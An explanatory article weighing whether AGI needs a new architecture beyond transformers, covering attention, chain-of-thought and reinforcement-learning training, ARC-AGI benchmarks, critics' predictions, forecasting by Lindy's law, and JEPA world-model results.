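# Does AGI need a new architecture beyond transformers? The arguments, and the tests that separate a new architecture from retrieval and agent engineering

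## What does it mean to say that AGI needs a new substrate?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system whose abilities are as general as human intelligence. Most of the strongest AI systems today are large language models, which generate text piece by piece. Most of these are based on the transformer, a neural-network design published in 2017 by a team mainly at Google. Some researchers and companies think that no amount of extra data, computing power or surrounding software will turn such a model into an AGI, and that the field needs a different "substrate". Others think the transformer is enough, or that engineers can add whatever is missing around it.

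In this debate, "substrate" usually means a model's architecture (the fixed design of its computation, including its layers, connections and internal state) together with the way the model learns. Elsewhere the word sometimes means the physical hardware. A claim that AGI needs a new substrate therefore usually combines at least two claims, one about architecture and one about learning, and it is easy to mistake evidence for one as evidence for the other. Distinguishing them requires some knowledge of what a transformer does.

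### How a transformer produces text

The model first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The original design, in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), used vectors of 512 numbers. The model then adds a signal for the token's position to each vector, because the next operation would otherwise ignore word order.

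That operation is attention. At every position the model multiplies the token's vector by three learned matrices and so obtains a query, a key and a value. The query encodes what information would be useful at this position, the key encodes what the position has to offer to others, and the value is the content it passes on. The model multiplies each query with all the keys to get a score for every pair of positions, scales the scores, converts them into proportions that add up to one (the "softmax" function), and uses the proportions to mix the values:

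Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values stacked into tables, and dₖ is the length of a key. In the sentence "Maria emptied the drawer and then locked it", a well-trained model might produce a query at "it" that matches the key at "drawer". The vector for "it" then takes in content from "drawer". The original model ran eight such comparisons in parallel, each with its own matrices, so that different ones could pick up different relations.

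After attention, a small feed-forward network processes each position separately. The two steps make up a layer, and each layer's output is the next layer's input. The 2017 model had six layers for reading a sentence and six for writing its translation. Most of today's language models keep only the writing half, with many more layers and a mask that stops each position from drawing on later ones. After the final layer, the model converts the last position's vector into a probability for each token in its vocabulary, selects a token, appends it to the text and runs again. Each new token passes through the same number of layers, whether the question is easy or hard.

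Training starts with random weights, the numbers inside the model's matrices. The procedure feeds in text, compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next, and adjusts every weight slightly to make that token more likely. Repeating this over a huge body of text is called pretraining. Developers normally freeze the weights afterwards. A user's later correction enters the context, the text the model is currently processing, and can affect the rest of that conversation, but it doesn't change the weights.

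### What developers have added

Much recent progress came from additions to this recipe. One is the chain of thought, the intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer and can then read back. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) tested this on existing models by putting a few worked examples, with the steps written out, before each question. This more than doubled the accuracy of the largest GPT and PaLM models on a set of mathematical word problems, but did little for small models.

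Two of their control experiments help explain the gain. When the model wrote a row of dots instead of the steps, it did about as well as with no chain of thought, so extra tokens alone were not the cause. Writing the reasoning after the answer did not help either, which counts against the idea that the worked examples merely call up relevant knowledge. The gain depended on the content of the steps and on writing them before the answer. Later work simplified the method, and *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) recounts that the instruction "Let's think step by step" is enough to prompt this reasoning.

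Reinforcement learning goes further and trains a model to reason in this way. The Chinese company DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started from an ordinary pretrained model and gave it questions with checkable answers. For each question the model wrote 16 attempts. A simple rule scored each attempt r on whether the final answer was right and the format correct, and the training procedure then computed how far the attempt stood above or below its group:

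A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training made attempts with a positive A more likely and attempts with a negative A less likely. This stage used no human-written reasoning. The resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. Taking the most common answer among several attempts raised the score to 86.7%.

Other additions are outside the model. Retrieval software searches a collection of documents and places relevant passages in the context. To use a tool, the model writes a request, such as for a calculation or a web search, and a program carries it out and returns the result as text. An agent loop repeats this until the task ends. The software that does all this is called the harness. The model and harness, together with any external memory and other models, form an agent stack. The transformer in this stack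 still computes the next token, as it does without these additions.

### Six places where something can be new

When a company announces a breakthrough, the novelty can lie at any of six levels, or at several of them.

| Level | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | The machine that runs the computation | The eight graphics processors on which Vaswani and colleagues trained their models |
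| Architecture | Layers, connections, internal state | The transformer's use of attention in place of recurrence, the step-by-step passing of a state from word to word |
| Training objective or learning rule | What training rewards, or how it alters weights | R1-Zero's reward for correct final answers |
| Training data | The material a model trains on | Machine-generated puzzles that a team from the chip maker NVIDIA used in a 2025 reasoning competition |
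| Procedure at answer time | How a system spends computation on one question | The vote among several attempts that took R1-Zero from 77.9% to 86.7% |
| Harness | The software around the model | A program that searches documents and adds passages to the context |

R1-Zero gained about 62 percentage points from training and another 9 from the vote, but this split doesn't cleanly separate the effect of training from that of computation at answer time. DeepSeek-AI found that the model's answers grew steadily longer during training, so some of the 62 points come from the model having learned to use more of this computation.

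The line between architecture and retrieval is also unclear, because attention is itself a form of retrieval. Whereas a database returns the record whose key matches a query, attention returns a blend of all the records, weighted by how well each key matches. The complaint that language models "only retrieve" can therefore refer to an outside database, to material in the context, or to patterns that training has left in the weights. Critics usually mean the patterns in the weights. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), for example, describes models without answer-time reasoning as limited to memorising and interpolating patterns from their training data. The foundation is a non-profit, co-founded by François Chollet, that runs a well-known series of reasoning benchmarks.

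In 2022, chain of thought was a prompting method that users applied to a finished model. (Researchers had earlier trained models to write intermediate steps, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge, but that required collecting large sets of written-out reasoning.) By the time of R1-Zero, it was a product of training. The ARC Prize Foundation traces the same path at OpenAI, from outside software to an internal harness to the model o1, and expects other good harness ideas to follow it. If that is right, the claim that a technique is "only the harness" can become outdated.

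Companies usually freeze a transformer's weights when they deploy it, but the architecture doesn't require this. In the foundation's 2024 competition, the breakthrough method was test-time training, which updates a model's weights while it works on a problem.

### Four theses that often pass for one

The mildest position is that scale is enough, so the same kind of model will reach AGI with more parameters, data and training computation. A second is that new training is enough. It keeps the transformer but changes what or how it learns, perhaps through reinforcement learning or a rule for learning after deployment. A third is that AGI needs a new architecture, because no training will get a transformer there, although another kind of neural network might. The most radical position is that deep learning itself, the training of many-layered networks by small adjustments to their weights, must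 be replaced or combined with something else, such as a symbolic reasoning system.

Evidence against one of these views is often presented as evidence for another further along. If bigger pretraining runs stopped improving models, that would weaken the view that scale suffices but not the other three. Similarly, R1-Zero's score rose fivefold from 15.6% with no change in architecture, so the starting score did not show a limit of transformers.

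Surveys of the debate tend to merge distinct positions. One example is *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND that language models largely drafted and the named researchers checked. It calls the dispute over scaling and architecture arguably the central one in AGI forecasting, and divides it into two camps. The optimistic camp relies on scale and also on "appropriate scaffolding", meaning tools, retrieval and chain of thought. The pessimistic camp groups together people who want better architectures, new training methods, or combinations of neural networks with symbolic reasoning, and people who doubt deep learning altogether. The report's example of a new training method is the computer scientist Yann LeCun's Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, even though its name describes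 it as an architecture. Two camps may be enough for forecasting, but they are too coarse for deciding what an experiment has shown.

A few writers reject the framing. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, argues that neither scale nor any single architectural advance can produce AGI, because general intelligence also has evolutionary, institutional and economic preconditions. On that view, a better architecture could be real progress but leave most of the problem unsolved.

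A design can be more efficient without being necessary. When Vaswani and colleagues introduced the transformer, the smaller of their two models scored 27.3 on English-to-German translation using BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. The best earlier system in their comparison, a combination of several networks, scored 26.4 and took roughly 23 times as much computation to train. This did not show that translation needed the transformer, because the older systems could already translate. Part of the saving in computation also depended on hardware. A recurrent network has to work through a sentence in order, while attention handles all positions at once in training, which suits graphics processors.

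To show that AGI *needs* a new architecture, someone would have to show either that no transformer can reach AGI with any training, or that doing so would cost more than any realistic budget. The second is a claim about a very large difference in efficiency. A design that halves the cost of training would be valuable to a company but wouldn't show that AGI needs a new architecture, while a millionfold saving might settle the question in practice.

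### Two definitions of AGI

How much efficiency matters depends on how AGI is defined. Some definitions are based on breadth of performance, regardless of how a system acquired its abilities. Sarma and colleagues, for instance, mainly use the term for systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level, across many domains.

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given its built-in knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of the tasks. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice on tasks new to both, the one that ends up more skilled is the more intelligent. Chollet argues that skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it with unlimited data or with knowledge they build in by hand. A person who plays chess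 well must have learned to, so their skill is evidence of a general ability to learn, but we can't infer the same from a chess program's skill.

A system can easily meet one definition of AGI and fail another. A model trained on vast numbers of examples of every office task might satisfy the performance-based definition but fail the one based on skill acquisition. A system that learned as quickly as a child, but had not yet learned anything, would do the reverse. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) uses several families of definition to test the claim that current systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, the paper found that the claim passed on the performance-based definition and failed on the one based on skill acquisition. Aguilera Briones chose and scored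 the definitions alone, so the details are open to dispute, but it is hard to deny that the definitions give different results.

The choice of definition changes what evidence would show that AGI needs a new architecture. Suppose one reaches the same abilities as a transformer from a thousandth of the training data. Under the breadth definition, it is equally general but needs less data. Under Chollet's, it is more intelligent, provided its designers have not built the missing knowledge in. People who use different definitions could therefore agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether AGI needed the new architecture.

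Chollet's framework also separates an "intelligent system", which learns, from the "skill program" it produces. His example of a skill program is a network that has finished training on a game. By analogy, a frozen language model looks like a skill program, but it is an open question how far it can also learn within its context.

### The ARC-AGI benchmarks

Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, to test skill acquisition. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, 3.3 on average, in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The rule might be to complete a symmetrical pattern or to pick out the most common shape. The test-taker then gets a new input grid and must produce the output grid, with the right size and every cell correct. Grids measure up to 30 by 30 cells, with ten possible colours. The tasks require only basic notions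 of objects, numbers, geometry and purposeful action, not language or learned facts. Every task is unique, and Chollet kept 200 of them private so developers could not prepare for them.

Most ARC-AGI-1 tasks require only one or two steps of reasoning, and brute-force search can solve many of them given enough computation, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the series. Reasoning models have since come close to the maximum score. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the grid format and the basic notions. According to the paper *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the designers included fewer tasks with near-trivial solutions and widened the range of difficulty. Many tasks now combine several rules or apply them in sequence. People need about 300 seconds for an average task, compared with about 30 for ARC-AGI-1.

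In ARC-AGI-3, from 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation replaced the fixed examples with small turn-based games. Each game is played on a 64-by-64 grid in 16 colours and has levels that build on one another. Depending on the game, the player can press a few keys, undo a move or select a cell. There are no instructions and no stated goal, so the player has to learn what the controls do and what counts as winning by trying things. The score depends on how few actions a system takes compared with people.

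*PotARCin* (2026), which examines whether models can reuse the rules they infer in ARC-AGI-1, points out that "skill acquisition" in these tests means learning within a single task, from its few examples. The term does not cover continual learning, the lasting improvement of a system through experience after deployment. A model with frozen weights could in principle get a perfect score on ARC-AGI-1 and retain nothing from it.

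## Who says transformers are not enough, and how have their predictions fared?

Critics find several faults in today's language models, including that they retain nothing between tasks. The best-known critics agree that making these models bigger won't produce AGI, but disagree about why. Only some of the causes they name are in the architecture.

### What each critic blames

Yann LeCun left his post as Meta's chief AI scientist in 2025 and started a company, AMI Labs, to pursue an alternative. He thinks the problem is what current models learn to predict. A language model predicts the next token and a video generator predicts pixels, whereas LeCun wants a model that predicts an abstract description of what comes next and ignores irrelevant detail. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article on the news site Transformer, splits his programme into two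 bets that could succeed or fail separately. One is on world models, which learn from observation how one event leads to another, and the other is on learning by acting and seeing what follows. Both bets concern training at least as much as network architecture.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued since the 1990s that neural networks go wrong on cases unlike their training examples. He blames their lack of symbolic machinery, meaning explicit rules that apply to any case. R&D World reports that in a Royal Society lecture in October 2025, he said attention and sequence prediction capture only one of the things a mind does, and called for hybrid systems with different parts for different jobs. His favourite example is AlphaFold 3, a Google DeepMind program that only predicts the structure of molecules. But AlphaFold 3 relies heavily on attention, which makes it an awkward example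 to use against transformers, and it supports specialised systems more than symbolic ones.

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, objects that language models learn from what people have written. He thinks an intelligent system should learn from the consequences of its own actions, and keep doing so for as long as it runs.

Jerry Tworek came to a similar view after believing, while at OpenAI, that large-scale reinforcement learning was the last missing piece. He has since founded Core Automation with Rohan Anil, who helped lead pretraining for Google's Gemini models. 机器之心's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026), a Chinese report on a conversation with the two founders, gives his reasons. Researchers design training tasks around the abilities they want and then test the model on similar tasks, so its scores rise. But users bring vaguer problems, in combinations that nobody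 trained for. When the model fails, staff collect the failures and retrain it, so the laboratory does the learning rather than the model. Tworek wants to build the ability to learn into the architecture, though he and Anil don't think this requires discarding the transformer.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, calls 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and thinks the field is now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers", but he names no single missing part. Llion Jones, a co-author of the 2017 transformer paper, describes the transformer as a local optimum, meaning that it beats every small variation on it, so researchers making small changes never reach a better design further away. Both are talking about how the field should spend its effort, and they could be right even if the next big improvement is a training method rather than a new architecture.

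Of the six, only Marcus wants to add something other than a neural network, while the changes the other five want could all be made within deep learning.

### Altman's bet on another architecture

In March 2026, a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, began to circulate as further support for the critics. Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* quotes him as betting that there is "another new architecture to find" and that it would be "as big of a gain as transformers were over LSTMs" (long short-term memory networks, the leading recurrent networks for language before 2017). In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Marcus read this as an admission about AGI and contrasted it with Altman's claim, fourteen months earlier, that OpenAI knew how to build AGI.

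Altman's words don't go that far. The remark appears to come from a talk to student programmers at Stanford on 14 February, in reply to a question about which undervalued area of AI might suddenly take off. The Stanford Daily's *Sam Altman projects AGI development, AI integration at TreeHacks* (2026) reports that he told second-year students in the same talk that they would "graduate into a world with AGI in it", which means about 2028. He also praised OpenAI's early decision to push deep learning as far as it would go, when many researchers expected existing methods to plateau.

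Expecting AGI soon is consistent with expecting a better architecture. Altman suggested that today's models are clever enough to help find one. His prediction is about the size of the gain it would bring, and he did not say that AGI requires it. Marcus is right that Altman didn't claim to have found such an architecture.

### The case for continuing with transformers

Sutton also wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, the essay that defenders of scaling cite most often. In it, he argued that general methods that exploit growing computing power have repeatedly beaten systems built around researchers' own understanding of a problem. In chess, for example, deep search beat programs that relied heavily on human chess knowledge. Defenders see the transformer as another such general method, and proposals for symbolic rules or specialised modules as the kind of approach that usually loses.

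In a message quoted by R&D World, Sutton has since praised Marcus for setting out the limits of language models. This may be consistent with the bitter lesson, although the article calls it a reversal. A model that depends on human writing may run short of it, unlike a system that generates its own experience. The bitter lesson is therefore a good argument against building in rules by hand, but a poor one against a new general-purpose architecture. The transformer was itself a new architecture, and it replaced an older one partly because it made better use of computing power.

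OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, offers more direct evidence. He said in 2026 that he was "70 to 80% there" on whether AGI had arrived, and expected it within a couple of years. By AGI he meant a system that could handle almost any intellectual task people do on a computer, though its abilities would still be uneven. According to Brockman, new model releases had raised the share of a person's tasks that AI could do from about 20% to about 80%. He said a colleague had been unable to get one model to do low-level systems engineering, but a newer model, given a design document, wrote the code, measured its performance and improved it. Brockman also argued that better pretraining makes every later stage easier, because a stronger model makes fewer mistakes when it practises. If he is right, scale and new training each make the other more productive, so it's misleading to ask which one is responsible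 for progress.

These are a company president's impressions, and nobody outside OpenAI can check the 80%. But critics LeCun and Tworek have a stake too, because both run companies whose value depends on the present approach falling short.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has for years defended what he calls the "big blob of compute" hypothesis, that computing power, good data and a training objective that can make use of them matter far more than clever techniques. Łukasz Kaiser, who co-wrote the transformer paper with Jones and later joined OpenAI, puts the burden of proof on those who propose a replacement.

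Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, give figures that support the defenders. They estimate that each year computing power per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5 and hardware spending by a factor of about 2.5, while better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of about 3. The product is about 11, which they round down to a tenfold yearly increase in "effective compute". They attribute most of the algorithmic gain to many small, accumulated changes and only a minor share to breakthroughs like the transformer. So an architecture can stay the same in outline and still become much more efficient. They don't treat the trend as guaranteed, and allow that the current approach may reach its natural limits by the end of the decade.

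Brockman also gave a practical rather than scientific reason for staying with one architecture. OpenAI pulled back from Sora, its video generator, because it was a separate, expensive line of development, and a company short of computing power struggles to sustain two. This makes Jones's worry more plausible, because even if a better architecture exists, a company has good commercial reasons not to divert resources to a design that will probably perform worse at first.

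### What researchers said in surveys

The survey result that critics cite most comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society that surveyed 475 people for a report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). Of the respondents, 76% said "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* described this more narrowly than the question did. "Current AI approaches" covers more than language models, and "scaling up" leaves out new training methods. Someone who thinks a transformer would reach AGI with a better learning rule could therefore answer "very unlikely". The result is evidence against the claim that scale is enough, but it doesn't show how many researchers think AGI needs a new architecture.

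The result also depends on who answered and when. About 67% of the respondents worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% chose reasoning and 31% chose robots and other embodied systems, so the 76% may be based on considerably fewer than 475 people. The project ran from summer 2024 to spring 2025, when reasoning models were new.

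Another AAAI question comes closer to Marcus's view. Respondents estimated the minimum percentage of symbolic techniques that human-level reasoning would require, and 61.8% said at least half. The remaining 38.2% said a quarter or less, which suggests the survey offered no option in between. The percentages are hard to interpret, because half of a system's code, half of its computation and half of its abilities are different quantities. Still, the answers show that many of these researchers expected symbolic methods to play a large part.

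Larger surveys have focused on dates. The most recent large-scale survey of experts, according to Sarma and colleagues in early 2026, was published in 2025 but collected its answers in 2023. The median respondent expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey a year before. The median for full automation of labour was 2116, and changes in framing could move the answers by ten to fifteen years. These dates don't show how many new architectures, if any, respondents thought would be needed.

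### Four predictions and what became of them

LeCun made one of the best-known predictions in a 2022 interview. He said that a model trained on text, however large, would never learn that pushing a table also moves an object resting on it, because he believed that no text explains this. Chatbots now answer such questions correctly, and they are still mostly transformers, so a new architecture was not necessary for this.

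It is harder to say what made the difference, because models grew while developers also added human feedback, reasoning training and images. A model could also have memorised LeCun's example from text that repeats it. Even so, his premise looks wrong. Writers rarely explain that objects on a table move with it, but many descriptions of trays, ships and trains imply it.

A prediction like this assumes that a task requires some mechanism and that transformers lack it. If a transformer then does the task, at least one assumption is false, but we don't learn which. The task may never have required the mechanism, or training may have produced it inside the network. Either way, transformers may still be unable to do something else that AGI would require. But if someone's intuitions about what networks can't do have been wrong several times, we should give less weight to the next claim based on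 those intuitions.

LeCun has conceded part of this. In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation, he says he was surprised by how well a simple form of prediction works for text, after he had spent at least ten years trying to make prediction work for video (LeCun, 2026).

LeCun's second prediction is that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence, because text contains too little data. Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* recounts his argument. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about one megabyte per second. That is roughly 6 × 10¹³ bytes, which LeCun rounds to 10¹⁴. He says a person would need 400,000 years to read that much text.

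Nobody is likely to find out whether LeCun was right, because developers no longer train their leading models on text alone. His argument is also weaker than it looks from the numbers, since children who are blind from birth receive none of this visual data and still develop full human intelligence. It is also about training data rather than architecture, so if he is right, the remedy could be to train a transformer on video.

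A related complaint of his has held up better. In a 2024 interview, excerpted in *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, he said that a 17-year-old can learn to drive in about 20 hours and a ten-year-old can learn to clear a dinner table in one go. He asked what kind of learning or reasoning architecture machines were missing. Cars can now drive themselves, but they needed far more practice than a teenager. The news site Transformer notes that the driving system of the robotaxi company Waymo has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation.

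The comparison is somewhat unfair because a teenager starts driving lessons with 17 years of experience of moving through the world, plus whatever evolution has built in. Chollet's measure of intelligence accounts for both. The gap is probably still large after that correction, but it could come from the architecture, the learning rule or the lack of similar earlier experience, and we can't tell which from the number of miles.

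Marcus's predictions are about scaling. In 2022 he argued that scaling was an empirical trend that could run out, as Moore's law did, and that it would not solve the core problems of language models. He later predicted that GPT-5 would disappoint. OpenAI's launch of the model drew considerable backlash from some users and commentators. Marcus counts that backlash and the weak reception of Meta's Llama 4 as successes for his predictions.

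Marcus has a fair claim about GPT-5. But a disappointing product is poor evidence about an architecture, especially when outsiders don't know how much extra training the product received. Progress after GPT-5 also makes it hard to say that the field hit a wall. The 2026 AI results listed by Genewein and colleagues include a proof about the equations of fluid flow and the translation of a 500,000-line software project into another programming language in under two weeks. Systems this capable usually combine a large model with reinforcement learning, long chains of thought and tools. Marcus can fairly say that scaling up pretraining did not achieve this by itself, but his opponents can reply that, as far as anyone outside the companies knows, it didn't take a new architecture either. Brockman accepts that the models still fail at some very basic tasks, so Marcus's claim about the core problems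 remains open.

The fourth prediction, Tworek's 2024 view that AGI might arrive in 2025, was too optimistic. Models improved greatly at reasoning, largely through the method he favoured, yet he no longer believes that it leads to AGI. 机器之心 reports that he found progress in the laboratory did not fully carry over into reliable work outside it. He may be right that models need to learn after deployment, but the same observation fits a less radical explanation, that the training tasks were too narrow or too few. He overestimated what one method would achieve in a year, but that doesn't show the method has reached its limit.

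### How far away could a new paradigm be?

In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander grants for the sake of argument that AGI needs a new paradigm, but rejects the common conclusion that it is therefore far away. He uses Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something can be expected to last about as long again as it already has. The transformer is nine years old, so we might expect the next shift of that size in about nine years. Modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, is sixteen years old, so we might expect a shift on that larger scale in about sixteen.

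The rule can be made exact. Suppose that the present is a random moment in the gap between the last shift and the next one. The fraction of the gap that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The next shift comes within t years if the whole gap is no longer than age + t, or in other words if the fraction already passed is at least age/(age + t). The probability of that is

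P(within t years) = 1 − age/(age + t) = t/(age + t)

For an age of 9 years, the chance within three years is 3/12, or 25%, and within nine years it is 9/18, or 50%. For an age of 16 years, the chance within five years is 5/21, or about 24%, and within sixteen years it is 50%. These match Alexander's figures. He concludes that even someone who thinks AGI needs a shift as big as the transformer or deep learning should put the chance of that shift within three to five years at 25%. Many people who expect language models to suffice give a similar date for AGI.

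The next table applies the formula to four of the landmarks Alexander lists. The multi-layer perceptron is an early neural network with more than one layer of connections.

| Last shift of the same size | Age in 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought (2024) | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
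| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 5.3 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Multi-layer perceptron (1967) | 59 years | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

If the formula gives a 25% chance of a transformer-sized shift within three years, it also gives a 25% chance of waiting more than 27. The probability falls so slowly as the wait gets longer that the average wait is infinite. Alexander's argument counts against being sure that AGI is distant, but it doesn't justify being sure that AGI is near.

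The answer also depends heavily on how big a shift AGI needs. Alexander places LeCun's proposals within deep learning, which suggests an age of nine years. Marcus wants to combine deep learning with something else, and one could argue for an age of sixteen years or much longer. Someone has to choose a row of the table before using the formula, so the formula can't determine which age is right.

Alexander's list allows a rough check of the rule. In 2013, three years after his date for modern deep learning, the rule would have given even odds of another shift by 2016, and the transformer came in 2017. In 1970, three years after the multi-layer perceptron, it would have given even odds by 1973 and 93% by 2010, the year of the next landmark on his list, modern deep learning. A sound rule will sometimes miss by that much, but two cases with such different results are too few to justify much confidence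 in this one.

The assumption that the present is a random moment is doubtful too. People are asking about new paradigms now because AI has advanced quickly, with more researchers and money than ever. Alexander thinks this growth will shorten the wait for a new paradigm, and AI systems will shorten it further by helping with research. He acknowledges that the easiest discoveries may already have been made, but notes that growing fields tend to produce major advances at a roughly constant rate.

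A larger gap in the argument is that the formula estimates when *some* shift of a given size will arrive, which might not be the one AGI needs. If only half of such shifts would supply the missing ability, the 25% chance within three years falls to about 12.5%. If AGI needs two of them in succession, the chance is lower still. Genewein and colleagues also found that most algorithmic progress comes from small changes, so the missing ability might arrive gradually rather than through a single shift.

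Even the right new architecture would take time to become a working system. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer. Alexander replies that companies spent most of those years building computing power, which they could now quickly use for a new design. He also expects them to keep alternatives in reserve and try them if scaling stalls, so progress would resume after a few months of confusion. That assumes one of the alternatives works at full size and runs well on existing machines. Anil, who is trying to build such an alternative, warns that an architecture has no practical value if it can't run efficiently on real hardware. A design that needed new chips or new training software could take years to catch up with transformers.

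## What do the proposed replacements change?

A proposal's name doesn't reliably show what is new in it. The best-known version of LeCun's Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA) consists of transformers. State-space models replace attention, but their developers train them on the same next-token task as any other language model. Program search can work without any neural network.

### Predicting descriptions instead of data

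If a video shows a ball rolling across a lawn, a model that predicts pixels has to guess the position of every blade of grass. A JEPA predicts a more abstract description, so it can ignore the grass and predict the path of the ball.

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, describe a large video model of this kind, built at Meta with LeCun among the authors. Their training procedure cuts a clip into small blocks and hides some of them. An encoder turns the visible blocks into vectors. A predictor takes these vectors, together with markers for the hidden positions, and estimates the vectors of the hidden blocks. A target encoder, which is a slowly changing copy of the encoder, processes the whole clip and supplies the answers. Training minimises the difference:

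loss = ‖P(Δ, E(x)) − sg(Ē(y))‖₁

Here x is the visible part of the clip, y is the whole clip, and Δ marks the hidden positions. E is the encoder, P is the predictor, and Ē is the target encoder. The double bars with subscript 1 denote the sum of the absolute differences, taken over the hidden blocks only. The stop-gradient, sg, means training treats the target as fixed and adjusts only the encoder and predictor.

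This kind of training can collapse, meaning that the encoder gives every clip the same vector. The predictor can then reach zero loss even though the model has learned nothing. This can't happen in next-token prediction because the targets are real tokens, which the model can't change.

V-JEPA 2 guards against collapse with the stop-gradient and with the way it updates the target encoder. After each training step, the target encoder's weights θ̄ move a small distance towards the encoder's weights θ:

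θ̄ ← mθ̄ + (1 − m)θ, with m just below 1

The target therefore can't change quickly to match the prediction. This prevents collapse in practice, but a collapsed encoder would still have zero loss.

A newer method, SIGReg, makes collapse costly. *JEPA-x* (2026) sets out how LeWorldModel, a small JEPA for control, uses it:

loss = ‖g(Z, a) − z‖² + βΩ(z)

The first term is the error in predicting the next representation z from past representations Z and an action a. The second is the SIGReg penalty, and β sets its strength. SIGReg projects a batch of representations onto many random directions and measures how far the values in each direction depart from a standard bell curve. A collapsed encoder produces a single spike, so it receives a large penalty. Fu, Siebert and colleagues (2026, *LeWAM*) removed SIGReg from LeWorldModel and tried to predict physical quantities from its representations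 in a simulated pushing task. They got an R² of 0.00, meaning that the representations explained none of the variation in those quantities.

### What JEPA robots can do

To control a robot, Assran and colleagues froze the V-JEPA 2 encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm. The predictor receives the encoded video, the arm's position and a proposed movement. At each step, the system encodes a photograph of the goal, samples many possible movements and predicts the result of each. It then samples new movements around those whose predicted results are closest to the goal, and repeats. The robot makes the first movement of the best plan, and the system replans from a new camera image.

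The team tested this on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. The table shows averages across both laboratories, with ten trials per task in each. Octo, the comparison system, learns to imitate demonstrations.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
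| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

In tests at one laboratory, Cosmos, a video-generation model from NVIDIA, never completed a pick-and-place task and needed four minutes to choose each movement, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2. Both models succeeded in 20% of attempts to grasp a box.

These results support planning in representation space, but they aren't evidence against transformers. V-JEPA 2's encoder and both of its predictors are transformers, and so are the main networks in Octo and Cosmos. The systems also differ in size, training data and method, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the JEPA objective.

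For pick-and-place, people also gave the robot two intermediate photographs, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination. The researchers tried several camera positions by hand before settling on one that worked. They note that as plans get longer, prediction errors accumulate and the number of possible plans grows exponentially.

Later work removed the need for the intermediate photographs. Without them, a planner that only tries to get closer to the goal fails, because moving the gripper down to the cup can make the scene look less like the final picture. French Tech Journal (2026), covering research related to LeCun's company, describes a paper from Meta, New York University, Mila and Brown that adds a higher-level world model above the step-by-step one. Success at pick-and-place from a single goal image rose from 0 to 70%. A large part of that gain comes from a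 better procedure at answer time.

### The newest results around AMI Labs

Yann LeCun's company raised $1.03 billion in its first funding round, according to Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). So far, the most informative results come from papers by LeCun and his academic collaborators, or by groups building on their methods, rather than from a company product.

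In one of these papers, from May 2026, David Klindt, LeCun and Randall Balestriero prove a theorem about LeJEPA, which combines prediction with SIGReg. Under strict conditions, LeJEPA recovers the variables that generated the data, such as an object's position and speed, up to a rotation of the coordinates. The hidden variables must follow a Gaussian distribution, and the data must cover the possible states roughly evenly. Tech Times summarises the theorem in *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026).

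The test used a simulated arm with two joints. When the training data covered the joint angles evenly, the model recovered them with an R² of about 0.95. When the data came from goal-directed movements, R² never exceeded 0.5. The architecture and objective were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the data. This is a problem for the wider programme, because a robot that does useful work spends most of its time in a narrow range of positions.

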